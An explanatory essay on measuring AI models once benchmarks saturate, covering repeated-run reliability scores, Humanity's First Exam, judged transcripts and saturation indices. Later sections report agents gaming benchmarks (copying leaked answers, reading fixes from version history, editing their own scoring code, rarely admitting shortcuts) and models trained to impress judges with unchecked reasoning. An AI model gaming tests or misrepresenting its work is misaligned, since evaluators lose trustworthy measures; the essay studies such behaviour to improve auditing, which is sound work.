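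Running some of the same systems in both rounds would help separate harder questions from better models, but no system in October was the same as in June. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra Pro and GPT-6 Astra among ProofCouncil's models, whereas ProofCouncil's main model in June was ChatGPT-5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil also used Gemini 3.1 Pro both times, but neither batch has a score for that model alone. Testing new models on the June problems wouldn't be a fair substitute, because the solutions have been public since then. Without a shared system or uncontaminated shared problems, the two batches' scores can't be linked.

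Evaluators can't always go back and run an older model. Anthropic deprecated Claude Sonnet 4.5, a step towards withdrawing it, on 30 September 2026, according to Runeval's *Model Radar* (2026). That was about a year after its release. Benchmark makers such as LiveBench also drop older models to save money. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) shows that Android Bench archived Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other models in July, on the same day it added newer ones.

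Open-weight models are a safer choice for linking rounds because an evaluator can keep a copy and run it on every new batch. But a model must solve some of the problems to be useful for this. Humanize failed all ten problems in October, so its result sets only a lower limit on how hard they were for Kimi K3. First Proof plans to test open-weight and closed systems separately in January 2027. If the two groups get different problems, the organisers will need to run at least one system on both sets to compare them.

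## What do easy items reveal when a model must pass them every time?

Evaluators can score old questions more strictly instead of writing new ones. A model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong on the next try, or after someone rewords it. Evaluators can ask each question several times, or in several versions, and give credit only when every answer is right.

### At least one success, or no failures

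*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k tries at an item succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over all items, so they equal the ordinary score when k is 1.

pass@k suits work that a program can check, such as code with good tests, because the user can run k tries and keep one that works. pass^k suits work where each failure does harm. An airline can't offer a customer five attempts at a refund and keep the best one.

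Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, give estimators for both. If an evaluator runs an item n times and sees c successes, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose a model passes four runs out of five, and k is 3. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of them avoid the failed run, so pass^3 is 40%. Every choice includes at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%.

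Raising the success rate to the power k, which here gives 0.8³, or 51%, overestimates pass^k on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used this method in a test of agents on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs per task, and reported a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 passed all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, so the unbiased estimate is 8.7%. For a task with 19 successes in 20 runs, raising the success rate to the 20th power adds 0.36 to the total, while the formula above adds nothing.

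### Random slips and fixed gaps

Suppose two models both score 97% on a single try. The first has a 3% chance of failing each item on any try, while the second always fails the same 3% of items and always passes the rest.

| | Fails every item 3% of the time | Always fails the same 3% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Single try | 97% | 97% |
| pass@4 | over 99.99% | 97% |
| pass^4 | 89% | 97% |

The first model can answer every item but can't be relied on to get any particular one right, while the second can't answer a few items but is dependable on the rest. Both can get the same ordinary score, even though a developer would need to fix different things in each.

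*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found two real models like this by asking them the same MMLU questions in several wordings. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average score, but the share of questions answered reliably was 10 points higher for Llama 3, while the share answered correctly at least sometimes was 9 points higher for Llama 3.1.

pass^k can also make a difference look bigger without adding information. If two models slip at random on every item, and score 97% and 98% on single tries, their pass^4 scores are 89% and 92%. The lead has grown from 1 point to almost 4, but its standard error has grown by the same factor, much as it did when Artificial Analysis deleted the solved problems from CritPt. Any new information has to come from the additional runs, which show how the failures are spread over the items.

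### Agents that succeed only sometimes

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to test customer-service agents. In τ-bench, one language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and changes orders in a database, and must follow the shop's written rules. It passes if the database ends up in the one correct state and its replies contain everything the customer needed to know.

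GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, passed about 61% of the 115 retail tasks on a single try, but its average chance of passing the same task eight times in a row (pass^8) was only about 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if the model had failed every task equally often, and 61% if it had always failed the same tasks and always passed the rest. So it could do some tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

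Some of this inconsistency may come from the simulated customer, whose wording also changes from run to run. Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' instructions until they saw no ambiguity, and examined every retail task that a model rarely passed across more than 40 runs. An agent can also pass while breaking the rules, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and only the transcript would show the lapse.

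Current agents have the same weakness. In the 20-run test of business tasks, Kimi K3 solved 94% of tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was under 18%. Claude Opus 5 had the best pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single tries and second on pass^20, with 46.9%. These pass^20 figures use the shortcut, so they are probably somewhat too high. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that scores on coding tasks fell by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3.

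The harness can affect the two measures differently. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compared a harness called SimpleAgent with having the model write its program in one pass. SimpleAgent raised pass@3 for all six models but pass^3 for only four. The two exceptions could be due to chance, since there were 17 tasks with five runs of each. But a harness may well help a model find a solution without helping it find one every time.

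None of these agent tests was close to saturation on single tries. A test whose questions the best models nearly always get right is more relevant to saturated benchmarks.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026. Kelly and colleagues started from simple mistakes by AI models that people had shared on social media, sorted them by the skill involved, and wrote new *seed* questions for each skill. They kept a seed only if it met these conditions:

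- It tested a single skill.
- At least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four tries.
- It was easy to explain, people could solve it without special knowledge, and a failure by a leading model would seem absurd.

321 seeds qualified. The finished test uses 136 of them, each with three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. That makes 136 families of four, or 544 prompts, covering 20 skills. In one prompt, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The public can see 112 prompts, and Google DeepMind keeps the other 432 private.

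In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that each of the 18 models answered every prompt six times, without web search or code. The main score, *family pass^4*, requires four correct answers to each of the four prompts in a family, 16 in total.

The top five models scored 96–98% on single tries and solved every family at least once. But their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. On the same measure, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

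GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its mistakes had been spread evenly, it would have got all 16 answers right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It actually did so 92.4% of the time, so its mistakes were concentrated in a few families. With six answers per prompt, it gave about 70 wrong answers. If Kelly and colleagues used the estimator above, a family loses at least two-thirds of its credit for a single wrong answer, so all 70 must have come from about 10 to 15 families. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore has trouble with a few families, although it sometimes answers their prompts correctly.

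The stricter score helps rank the top five models, which were too close to separate on single tries. On family pass^4, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 12 points, or about 2.9 standard errors if each family counts as one observation.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the remaining mistakes to visual errors. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% involved positions, directions or paths in an image, and 23% involved counting objects. Many visual errors were to be expected because images appear in 79 of the 136 families, but the models also went wrong on prompts with images at least about twice as often as on prompts with text alone. Giving them more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

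These scores will overstate how often models fail on easy tasks in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues chose the questions partly because a model had failed them and partly because the failure would surprise people. Requiring a failure is a fairly weak filter. If all five models failed a question on 3% of tries, the 20 tries would include at least one failure almost half the time. Requiring surprise probably distorts the sample more, since it favours questions that make good anecdotes over dull ones that matter just as much at work.

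The scores also don't show that people are more reliable. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the top models' single-attempt scores. If people's errors were spread evenly, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about a fifth of the time.

Strict scoring also makes wrong answer keys more harmful, because one bad key makes every model that answers correctly fail the whole family. Leaks become more harmful too, because a model that has memorised an answer will probably give it every time. A leak can therefore turn an item the model passes half the time into one it always passes.

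Google DeepMind is running a public competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Adding the winning questions would create headroom but, like any adversarial filtering, would make the test even less representative of easy tasks.

### Does reliability simply follow from a high score?

Repeated testing is hardly worth the expense if models become consistent as soon as they master a task. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that this is roughly what happens. They took 100 items from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging whether film reviews are positive to answering graduate-level science questions. Nine models answered each item in 24 versions, which changed the wording, the worked examples or the randomness setting, or added stray characters. The researchers called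 a model *robust* on an item if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

Across the combinations of model and dataset, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. Every model scored 95–97% on the film reviews and was robust on 81–94% of the items. If their mistakes had been random, they would have been robust on only 33–54%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may be able to put less effort into measuring robustness, because it will improve along with performance.

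The correlation is convincing as a broad trend, but it comes largely from comparing easy datasets with hard ones. Benchmark users usually want to compare models on the same dataset, where the correlation is weaker. The models' scores on film reviews were within 2 points of one another, but their robustness differed by up to 13 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, two open-weight OpenAI models scored 1 point apart, but the larger was robust on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%, a difference of more than three standard errors.

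*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* found the same pattern on GSM8K. Four models within 2.8 points of one another in accuracy differed by up to 11.1 points in the share of questions they answered reliably. Across all the models tested, accuracy and reliability gave similar rankings (Kendall's tau was between 0.83 and 0.93 on each benchmark). Accuracy is therefore a good guide to large differences in reliability but a poor one for choosing between two models with nearly equal accuracy.

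A model can also be robust in this sense without being right every time, because giving the same wrong answer to all 24 versions counts as robust. The second model in the 97% example would have perfect robustness, although it always gets the same 3% of items wrong.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring a correct answer to every paraphrase of a question. The gap between this strict score and the ordinary one was smaller for the strongest models but remained even at high accuracy. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed models, made only mild changes to the prompts, and caution that their result may not extend to agents that use tools. The 12-point spread among the top five models on Humanity's First Exam is good evidence that reliability still needs to be measured separately for frontier models.

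### How many tries does it take?

Failures on easy items are rare, so it takes many tries to compare how often two models fail. Suppose one model passes 99.0% of the time and another 99.5%. The first makes twice as many mistakes, which could matter a great deal to a company that handles a million requests a month. The number of independent trials needed for each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

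where 1.96 is the usual threshold for a real difference and 0.84 gives the evaluator an 80% chance of reaching it. For these two models, n is about 4,700. With half as many trials, the evaluator would miss the difference about half the time.

A model that passes every trial may still fail occasionally. A model with a 1% failure rate will pass 300 independent trials in a row about one time in twenty, so 300 successes can't rule out that rate with much confidence.

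Rerunning the same items takes less work than writing new ones, but reruns aren't independent trials. Running the 544 prompts of Humanity's First Exam nine times each would give 4,896 answers. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for question templates shows that these are equivalent to about 1,440 independent answers. Even unlimited reruns would be equivalent to only about 1,800, and the overlap between prompts in a family lowers the figure further. This limit applies to claims about easy questions in general. If the evaluator only wants to know how often a model fails on these particular prompts, each rerun counts as a separate trial.

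Identical reruns also add no information about a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because its pass^k equals its ordinary score. An evaluator needs variants to find out whether such a model would fail after a small change. Kelly and colleagues use both reruns and variants for this reason, but a single family score can't show whether a failure came from rerunning a prompt or from changing it. Publishing pass^4 for single prompts next to the family score would help separate these two causes.

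### Cost and time per solved item

Developers can sometimes get more reliable answers by using more computing. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are random. If it answers three times and goes with the majority, it will be right 97% of the time, and its chance of passing an item on all four of four attempts (pass^4) will rise from 66% to 89%. The model hasn't changed, but each answer now takes three times as much computing. A reliability score therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how much computing the answers took.

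Cost can also be a measure in its own right, and it can keep falling after accuracy has reached its maximum. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) proposes to keep using it once accuracy no longer separates the agents, by measuring efficiency and reliability. The paper also compares the agents' confidence with their results. Runs passed 93% of the time, while the agents reported an average confidence of only 32%.

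The simplest measure of efficiency is the total money or time spent on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of items solved. OpenAI reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. That works out to about 55 minutes per solved task for GPT-6 Astra and 114 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

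These figures matter to anyone paying for the work, but they depend on more than the model's ability. The developer sets the price, and could halve the cost per solved item without changing the model. Users choose how long the model reasons. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its Intelligence Index at low effort, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, for $10.04. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at maximum effort, for $1.27. Working time also depends on the servers and the harness. Counting tokens removes the effect of price, but developers divide text into tokens differently, so the same answer may take more tokens for one model than for another.

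Average cost per solved item can also make a model look worse for solving harder items. Suppose model A solves ten easy tasks at $1 each and fails everything else at almost no cost. Model B solves the same ten tasks for $1 each and ten hard ones for $9 each. B averages $5 per solved task and A averages about $1, although B is at least as good at everything. The evaluator should compare costs only on items that both models solve, which is easy on a saturated test because both solve nearly every item.

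The number of actions a model takes may reflect its ability better than the cost of the run does, at least when the task is to work out how something unfamiliar behaves. In ARC-AGI-3, the model has to discover the rules of a small game by playing it, so needing fewer actions suggests that it learns faster. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a run that cost $19,000, and that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The comparison with people, like the score, therefore has little room left to show improvement, but action counts could still rank models against each other.

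## Can a model's ability be read from how it solves items it gets right?

The number of actions is only one detail in a transcript, the full record of how a model solved an item. If more capable models produce visibly better transcripts, evaluators could keep comparing models on items that all of them pass.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, an October 2026 study by LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and others, tested this idea. A language model that compared transcripts of solved items predicted fairly well how new models would do on harder ones, especially in coding and cybersecurity. However, how much the method improves predictions depends heavily on the baseline, and the predictions were worst when models changed most.

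### Simulating saturation

On a benchmark that models have truly solved, nobody can check such predictions, because it has no harder items left. The researchers therefore simulated saturation with past models and benchmarks:

1. They grouped models by the half-year of their release. The models of one half-year were the *targets*, and those of the half-year before were the *references*.
2. They fitted item response theory to all the results in each of four domains: science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.
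3. Items that the three ablest references all solved became the easy set, which stood in for a saturated benchmark. The rest became the hard set.
4. They measured each model's ability on the hard set alone.
5. They drew up to 100 items from the easy set, spread over four levels of difficulty, and kept only the transcripts of correct answers.

A prediction method estimated the targets' abilities from these transcripts and the references' measured abilities. Its input included no hard items or failed attempts. The main test had 16 targets from late 2025 and early 2026, all models that show their reasoning.

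The researchers compared four methods. One measured simple features of each transcript, such as its length and the number of hedging words, self-corrections and tool calls. Another turned each transcript into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content. In *absolute scoring*, a language model judge rated one transcript at a time from 1 to 10. In *pairwise judging*, the judge read two correct transcripts for the same item and had to pick the one from the more capable model.

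### From verdicts to an ability

The judge was always one of the three strongest references, so it was often weaker than the models it judged. It judged every pair of transcripts in both orders, because judges can favour a transcript for its position.

Suppose the judge prefers a target to a certain reference in w of n verdicts. The researchers convert this into log odds:

ℓ = log( (w + 1) / (n − w + 1) )

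The added ones keep the result finite when one model wins every time. To translate log odds into ability, the researchers also had the judge compare the references with one another. Their abilities are known, so these verdicts show how much the log odds rise for each unit of ability. This slope, k, is the judge's *sensitivity*. The estimate is then

target's ability = reference's ability + ℓ / k

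If the judge prefers the target in 75 of 100 verdicts, ℓ is about 1.07. If the judge's sensitivity is 1.5, the target's estimated ability is 0.7 units above the reference's. If the sensitivity is 0.5, the gap is 2.1 units, so any bias in the verdicts distorts the estimate more when the judge is less sensitive.

The final estimate is a weighted average over all references and benchmarks. Benchmarks on which the judge was sensitive and consistent get more weight, and those on which it tended to favour the weaker model get no weight. When there is little evidence, the formula pulls the estimate towards the references' average.

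### How accurate were the predictions?

The easy set's scores contain no information here, because every transcript is of a correct answer. The study's baseline therefore gives every target the average ability of the references. These are the mean squared errors, where lower is better:

| Method | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
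| Text features | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.69 | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Absolute scoring | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut the error by a factor of five. Its estimates were typically off by about half a unit of ability (the square root of 0.26). For an item with a discrimination of 1, that is the difference between passing 50% and 62% of the time. This is accurate enough to estimate a model's ability roughly, but not to distinguish models of similar ability.

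The study's significance test also penalises methods whose predictions vary across references. By this test, pairwise judging beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. In the first two, models work as agents over many steps, so two successful runs can differ in many ways, while a science answer may be a few lines long. The study can't rule out that subject has a larger effect than format.

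Coding and cybersecurity transcripts also predicted ability in science and mathematics about as well as science and mathematics transcripts did. The judge was evidently detecting general ability, so an estimate from judged transcripts may reveal little about a model's particular strengths.

### What if the reasoning is hidden?

The researchers removed one part of the transcript at a time to find out which parts matter. They used fewer items in this test, so the errors for complete transcripts differ slightly from those above.

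| What the judge saw | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete transcript | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| No reasoning | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| No tool calls or results | no tools used | no tools used | 0.17 | 0.79 |

Removing the reasoning made errors three to four times as large in science, coding and cybersecurity, and in science the judge did worse than the baseline. Errors also rose in mathematics, but that could be chance. Tool calls mattered a great deal in cybersecurity and not at all in coding, although they made up about half the text in both.

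This is a practical problem, because the developers of the leading closed models usually don't release the reasoning. The researchers tested six such models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding with their reasoning hidden. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six. Nobody has shown the same for closed models in the other three domains, and it seems unlikely to work in science without the reasoning.

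### Would a simple trend have done as well?

The baseline assumes that new models are no better on average than those released six months earlier. Anyone who follows AI would expect them to be better, and the study's measurements show ability rising with release date in every domain. A fairer baseline would extend the recent trend, but the study doesn't include one.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* allows a rough check because it lists each model's ability, estimated from easy and hard items together. Average coding ability rose from −0.91 in early 2025 to 0.31 in late 2025. Adding the same rise again predicts 1.52 for every model of early 2026. Their actual average was 1.33. The prediction's mean squared error is 0.14, compared with 1.15 for the baseline on the same scale, so the trend removes about seven-eighths of the baseline's error without using any transcripts.

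The same calculation for all four domains gives the share of the baseline's error that remained in early 2026:

| Domain | Trend | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 13% | 7% |
| Cybersecurity | 15% | 12% |
| Science | 26% | 56% |
| Mathematics | over 200% | 139% |

Judging was only slightly more accurate than the trend in coding and cybersecurity, and much less accurate in science. Both failed in mathematics, where progress slowed. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the judging errors are for ability on hard items only. Each figure is based on about eight models.

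However, a trend can't distinguish between models released at the same time, which is what most users of a benchmark want to do. The best evidence that judging can do this comes from coding in late 2025. Those eight models ranged from −0.90 to 1.12, so assigning all of them their true average would have left about 30% of the baseline's error. Pairwise judging left 6%, so the judge must have told strong models from weak ones. In early 2026 the models were closer together, as models at the top of a saturated benchmark usually are. Assigning the true average would have left 9% of the error and judging left 7%, which is little evidence that the judge could separate them.

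### When a new kind of model arrives

The first large group of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in early 2025. The judges and references dated from late 2024. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 0.24 for the three targets of the older type and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The judge placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. If discrimination is 1, a model whose ability is 2.5 units above its estimate passes 92% of the items that evaluators expect it to pass half the time.

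Unfamiliar text doesn't fully explain the failure, because the error only fell to 3.37 when the researchers hid the reasoning, and even that drop could be chance. This kind of failure is the worst one for safety decisions, because an evaluator who needs an upper bound on ability would have received a reassuringly low estimate just as ability jumped.

Smaller failures were common. The researchers repeated the science and mathematics tests for five half-years, and pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten cases. Adding transcripts didn't reliably improve the estimates, and it made them worse for mathematics in early 2026. If a judge is biased in the same direction on every item, extra items make the wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it.

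The simulation was also easier than real saturation, because an item could count as easy even if weaker models had failed it. When the researchers kept only items that every reference and target had solved, pairwise judging's error rose from 19% of the baseline's to 49%. The figure was 19% in coding, 40% in cybersecurity, 81% in mathematics and 118% in science. On a benchmark that every model has solved, it is therefore more realistic to expect pairwise judging to halve the error than to cut it to a fifth.

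The method also needs reference models whose abilities were estimated from harder items, which a saturated benchmark lacks. An evaluator could keep using old references, but the estimates get worse as the references age. For science models of early 2026, the error was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year, 0.47 with those one half-year older, and 10.39 with those from 2023. An error of 0.47 is no better than the baseline's with up-to-date references. Using the newly estimated models as the next references would avoid relying on old models but pass on any error in their estimates. Transcripts can probably extend a benchmark's useful life by a year or so, but someone still has to write harder items.

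### What does the judge respond to?

One of the study's examples is a physics question about a quantum system with two possible energy values. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, recalled the standard result and answered in a few lines. GLM-5.2 wrote a derivation about three times as long. The judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer whichever came first, and praised its rigour. GLM-5.2 was the more capable model, but its derivation wrongly gave the sum of the squares of +1 and −1 as 1 instead of 2. The judge missed this error, so it had rewarded GLM-5.2 for giving a derivation that it hadn't checked properly.

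Length alone can't explain the results, since the text features included length and predicted much less well. But judges do respond to other surface cues. In *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026), judges compared answers to questions from five benchmarks without seeing the answer key. On four of the five, the resulting rankings were close to the rankings by accuracy. Using only pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong lowered the average agreement (Kendall's tau) only from 0.80 to 0.68. This result, from different models and tasks, supports the October study.

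Part of that agreement arose because weaker models often failed to stop after the final answer and repeated parts of it. In an experiment on 500 pairs, the judge chose the first answer 65% of the time, but only 29% of the time after Remeli and Hardt added repeated text to it. The effect disappeared when one answer was right and the other wrong, but on solved items both are always right. A developer could therefore raise a model's place in such a ranking by fixing the stopping problem, without making the model any better at the task.

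Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, reduced the number of language-model calls needed for pairwise judging on saturated benchmarks. They entered eight models' answers to each item in a knockout tournament, and a language model refined the judging criteria between rounds. For one programming task, it added a check for whether the code rejects 3.0, a whole number stored as a decimal. The method needs about 12 calls per item, compared with 28 for judging every pair. On four old benchmarks, its rankings correlated between 0.83 and 1.00 with those from judging every pair.

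But the same model, GPT-5.5, judged both versions, so their agreement shows that the tournament is a good shortcut, not that the ranking is right. Chen and colleagues didn't check the ranking against harder items. Their criteria for code also include readability, which matters to users but which the original benchmark didn't measure. Where the judge finds a real error, such as accepting 3.0, the benchmark's makers could add that case to the automatic tests. Models that make the error would then fail the item without a judge.

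### Training for the judge

If rankings began to depend on judged transcripts, developers would have a reason to make transcripts look capable. They could run a similar judge during training and reward the transcripts it rates highly. The model might then learn to add derivations, checks and confident explanations whether or not they help. The calibration relies on older reference models that had no such training, so it wouldn't reveal this, and the new model would appear more capable than it is.

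Neither Remeli and Hardt nor the October study tested models trained in this way. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows that rewriting a web agent's stated reasoning, while leaving its actions and observations unchanged, led judges to accept many failed runs as successes.

Judging how models solve items could also make leaks matter again. On an item that every model passes, a leaked answer no longer changes the ranking by score. But a model that has trained on a good worked solution can probably reproduce it, and a judge may mistake that for ability.

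In the October study, hiding the models' messages from the judge made no significant difference in any domain, so evaluators can leave them out to remove one way for a model to influence the judge. They can also keep a few hard items secret and check the predictions against them. The larger danger is that a model that has learned to write for a judge will produce less trustworthy transcripts, which safety teams read for signs of deception or dangerous plans.

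### Was the pass earned?

The October study relied on each benchmark's own grading, so a run that passed by a shortcut would have counted as a correct solution. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of such shortcuts found in transcripts. Agents meant to research factual questions found the benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers. On SWE-bench, some looked up the repaired code in the project's version history. Others changed the code that scored them.

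Kirgis and colleagues respond to the objection that finding a shortcut is itself a skill. They argue that a benchmark should predict how an agent will do elsewhere, where the shortcut may not exist. For example, a programmer at work can't copy from a future version of the project.

Auditors now apply this kind of check on a larger scale. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examines 3,810 passing runs and, among the unearned passes, separates those that exploited the test or misrepresented the work from the rest. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has a language model give each of 1,300 long programming runs a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A first suspicious step, such as opening a solution file, scores about 0.3, and a deliberate bypass in the submitted work scores at least 0.85.

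To detect cheating, an auditor has to check what the agent did against what the instructions allowed, as well as search what it wrote for an admission. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and studied 681 runs that two judges agreed were cheating. The agent named the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid in only 59% of those runs.

Even when a model passes an item's tests without cheating, its solution may not be good enough to use. METR (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Unlike human programmers, the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

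Transcripts can also show that an agent failed because the task was faulty. In the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test, Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as answer keys that broke the airline's rules. Without those tasks, the agents' average pass^5 rose from 21% to 40%. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but transcripts of the sound tasks showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break the rules when a customer kept pushing for an exception.

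Language models are better at finding tasks that might be faulty than at deciding whether they are. On the same 50 tasks, GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 faulty ones but also 12 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 faulty ones and 9 sound ones. People also disagree. A team at Amazon that separately reviewed the tasks by hand reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50.

False alarms do the most harm when unearned passes are rare. Suppose a model passes 475 of 500 items, 10 of them by a shortcut. A judge that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate passes will flag 33 runs, 23 of them legitimate. Removing all 33 lowers the score from 95% to 88%, when the correct score is 93%. An error that large would hide the differences between the best models, so people need to check every flagged run before it changes a score.

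## What do benchmarks that stayed useful have in common?

Each method so far is meant to keep a single benchmark useful. Comparing many benchmarks could also show which design choices make them last. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues charted 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, and found that even before today's chatbots, a large fraction quickly approached saturation. They didn't analyse the causes, but Akhtar and colleagues tried to in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, the study that found high saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks.

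The researchers started from 61 reports that major developers had published between January 2022 and November 2025, which together used 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring rules and enough recent results, and dropped those that appeared in fewer than five reports. They then added some to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English. The final 60 were between 1 and 114 months old. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its size, its answer format and who wrote the items.

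### The saturation index

The study's index compares the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap. If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to SE. The study calls an index of 0.9 or more very high, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything below that very low. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

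Suppose the best model scores 92% on a test of 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 89%. The ordinary formula gives this 3-point gap a standard error of 1.3 points, so R is 2.3 and the index is 0.005, or very low. But Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root, about 32. The standard error then rises to 7.4 points, R falls to 0.41, and the index rises to 0.85, or high.

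They use the square root of the item count because the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the full count would give the few huge ones extremely small errors. Leaderboards often mix scores from different test setups, so a larger error may be reasonable, but there is no reason for that extra noise to depend on the square root of the item count. On a test of 1,000 items, the label "high" covers gaps as large as about 3.4 ordinary standard errors, which most statisticians would call a clear difference.

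The choice matters for real benchmarks too. Akhtar and colleagues give details for five of them, and the last column below recalculates the index with the full number of items:

| Benchmark | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with the full item count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 1.0 point | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
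| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | under 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | under 0.001 (very low) |

All five benchmarks in the table change category. Akhtar and colleagues found that only 18% of all 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category when they switched to the full count. When they ignored test size, 23% stayed, and when they compared the best model with the third-best instead of the fifth-best, 48% did. They note that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring category, though three of the five in the table skip at least one category.

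The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 between the versions. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks by saturation but poor for counting how many are saturated. Using the full count lowers every index, so the figure of 29 out of 60 could only fall, probably by a lot.

### Six hypotheses

The study tested six common beliefs about what makes a benchmark saturate faster:

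| Expected to saturate faster | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public items, compared with private ones | 56 and 4 | No reliable difference |
| English only, compared with several languages | 44 and 16 | More saturated, but 16 months older on average |
| Synthetic or partly synthetic items, compared with human-written ones | 5 fully synthetic, 13 mixed, 42 human-written | Synthetic ones are less saturated so far, but recent |
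| Closed answers such as multiple choice, compared with open ones | 28 and 31 | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used benchmarks | All 60 | Slightly more saturation with age, none clearly due to use |
| Items built from templates, compared with varied ones | 14 and 46 | No reliable difference |

Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict the index from many of these properties together. Age and the number of items had the most consistent effects, while privacy, answer format and templates had no reliable effect. The regression explained 88% of the variation in the index across the 60 benchmarks it was fitted to. With so many properties and so few benchmarks, it would probably predict the index much less accurately for new ones.

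### Why would older benchmarks saturate more?

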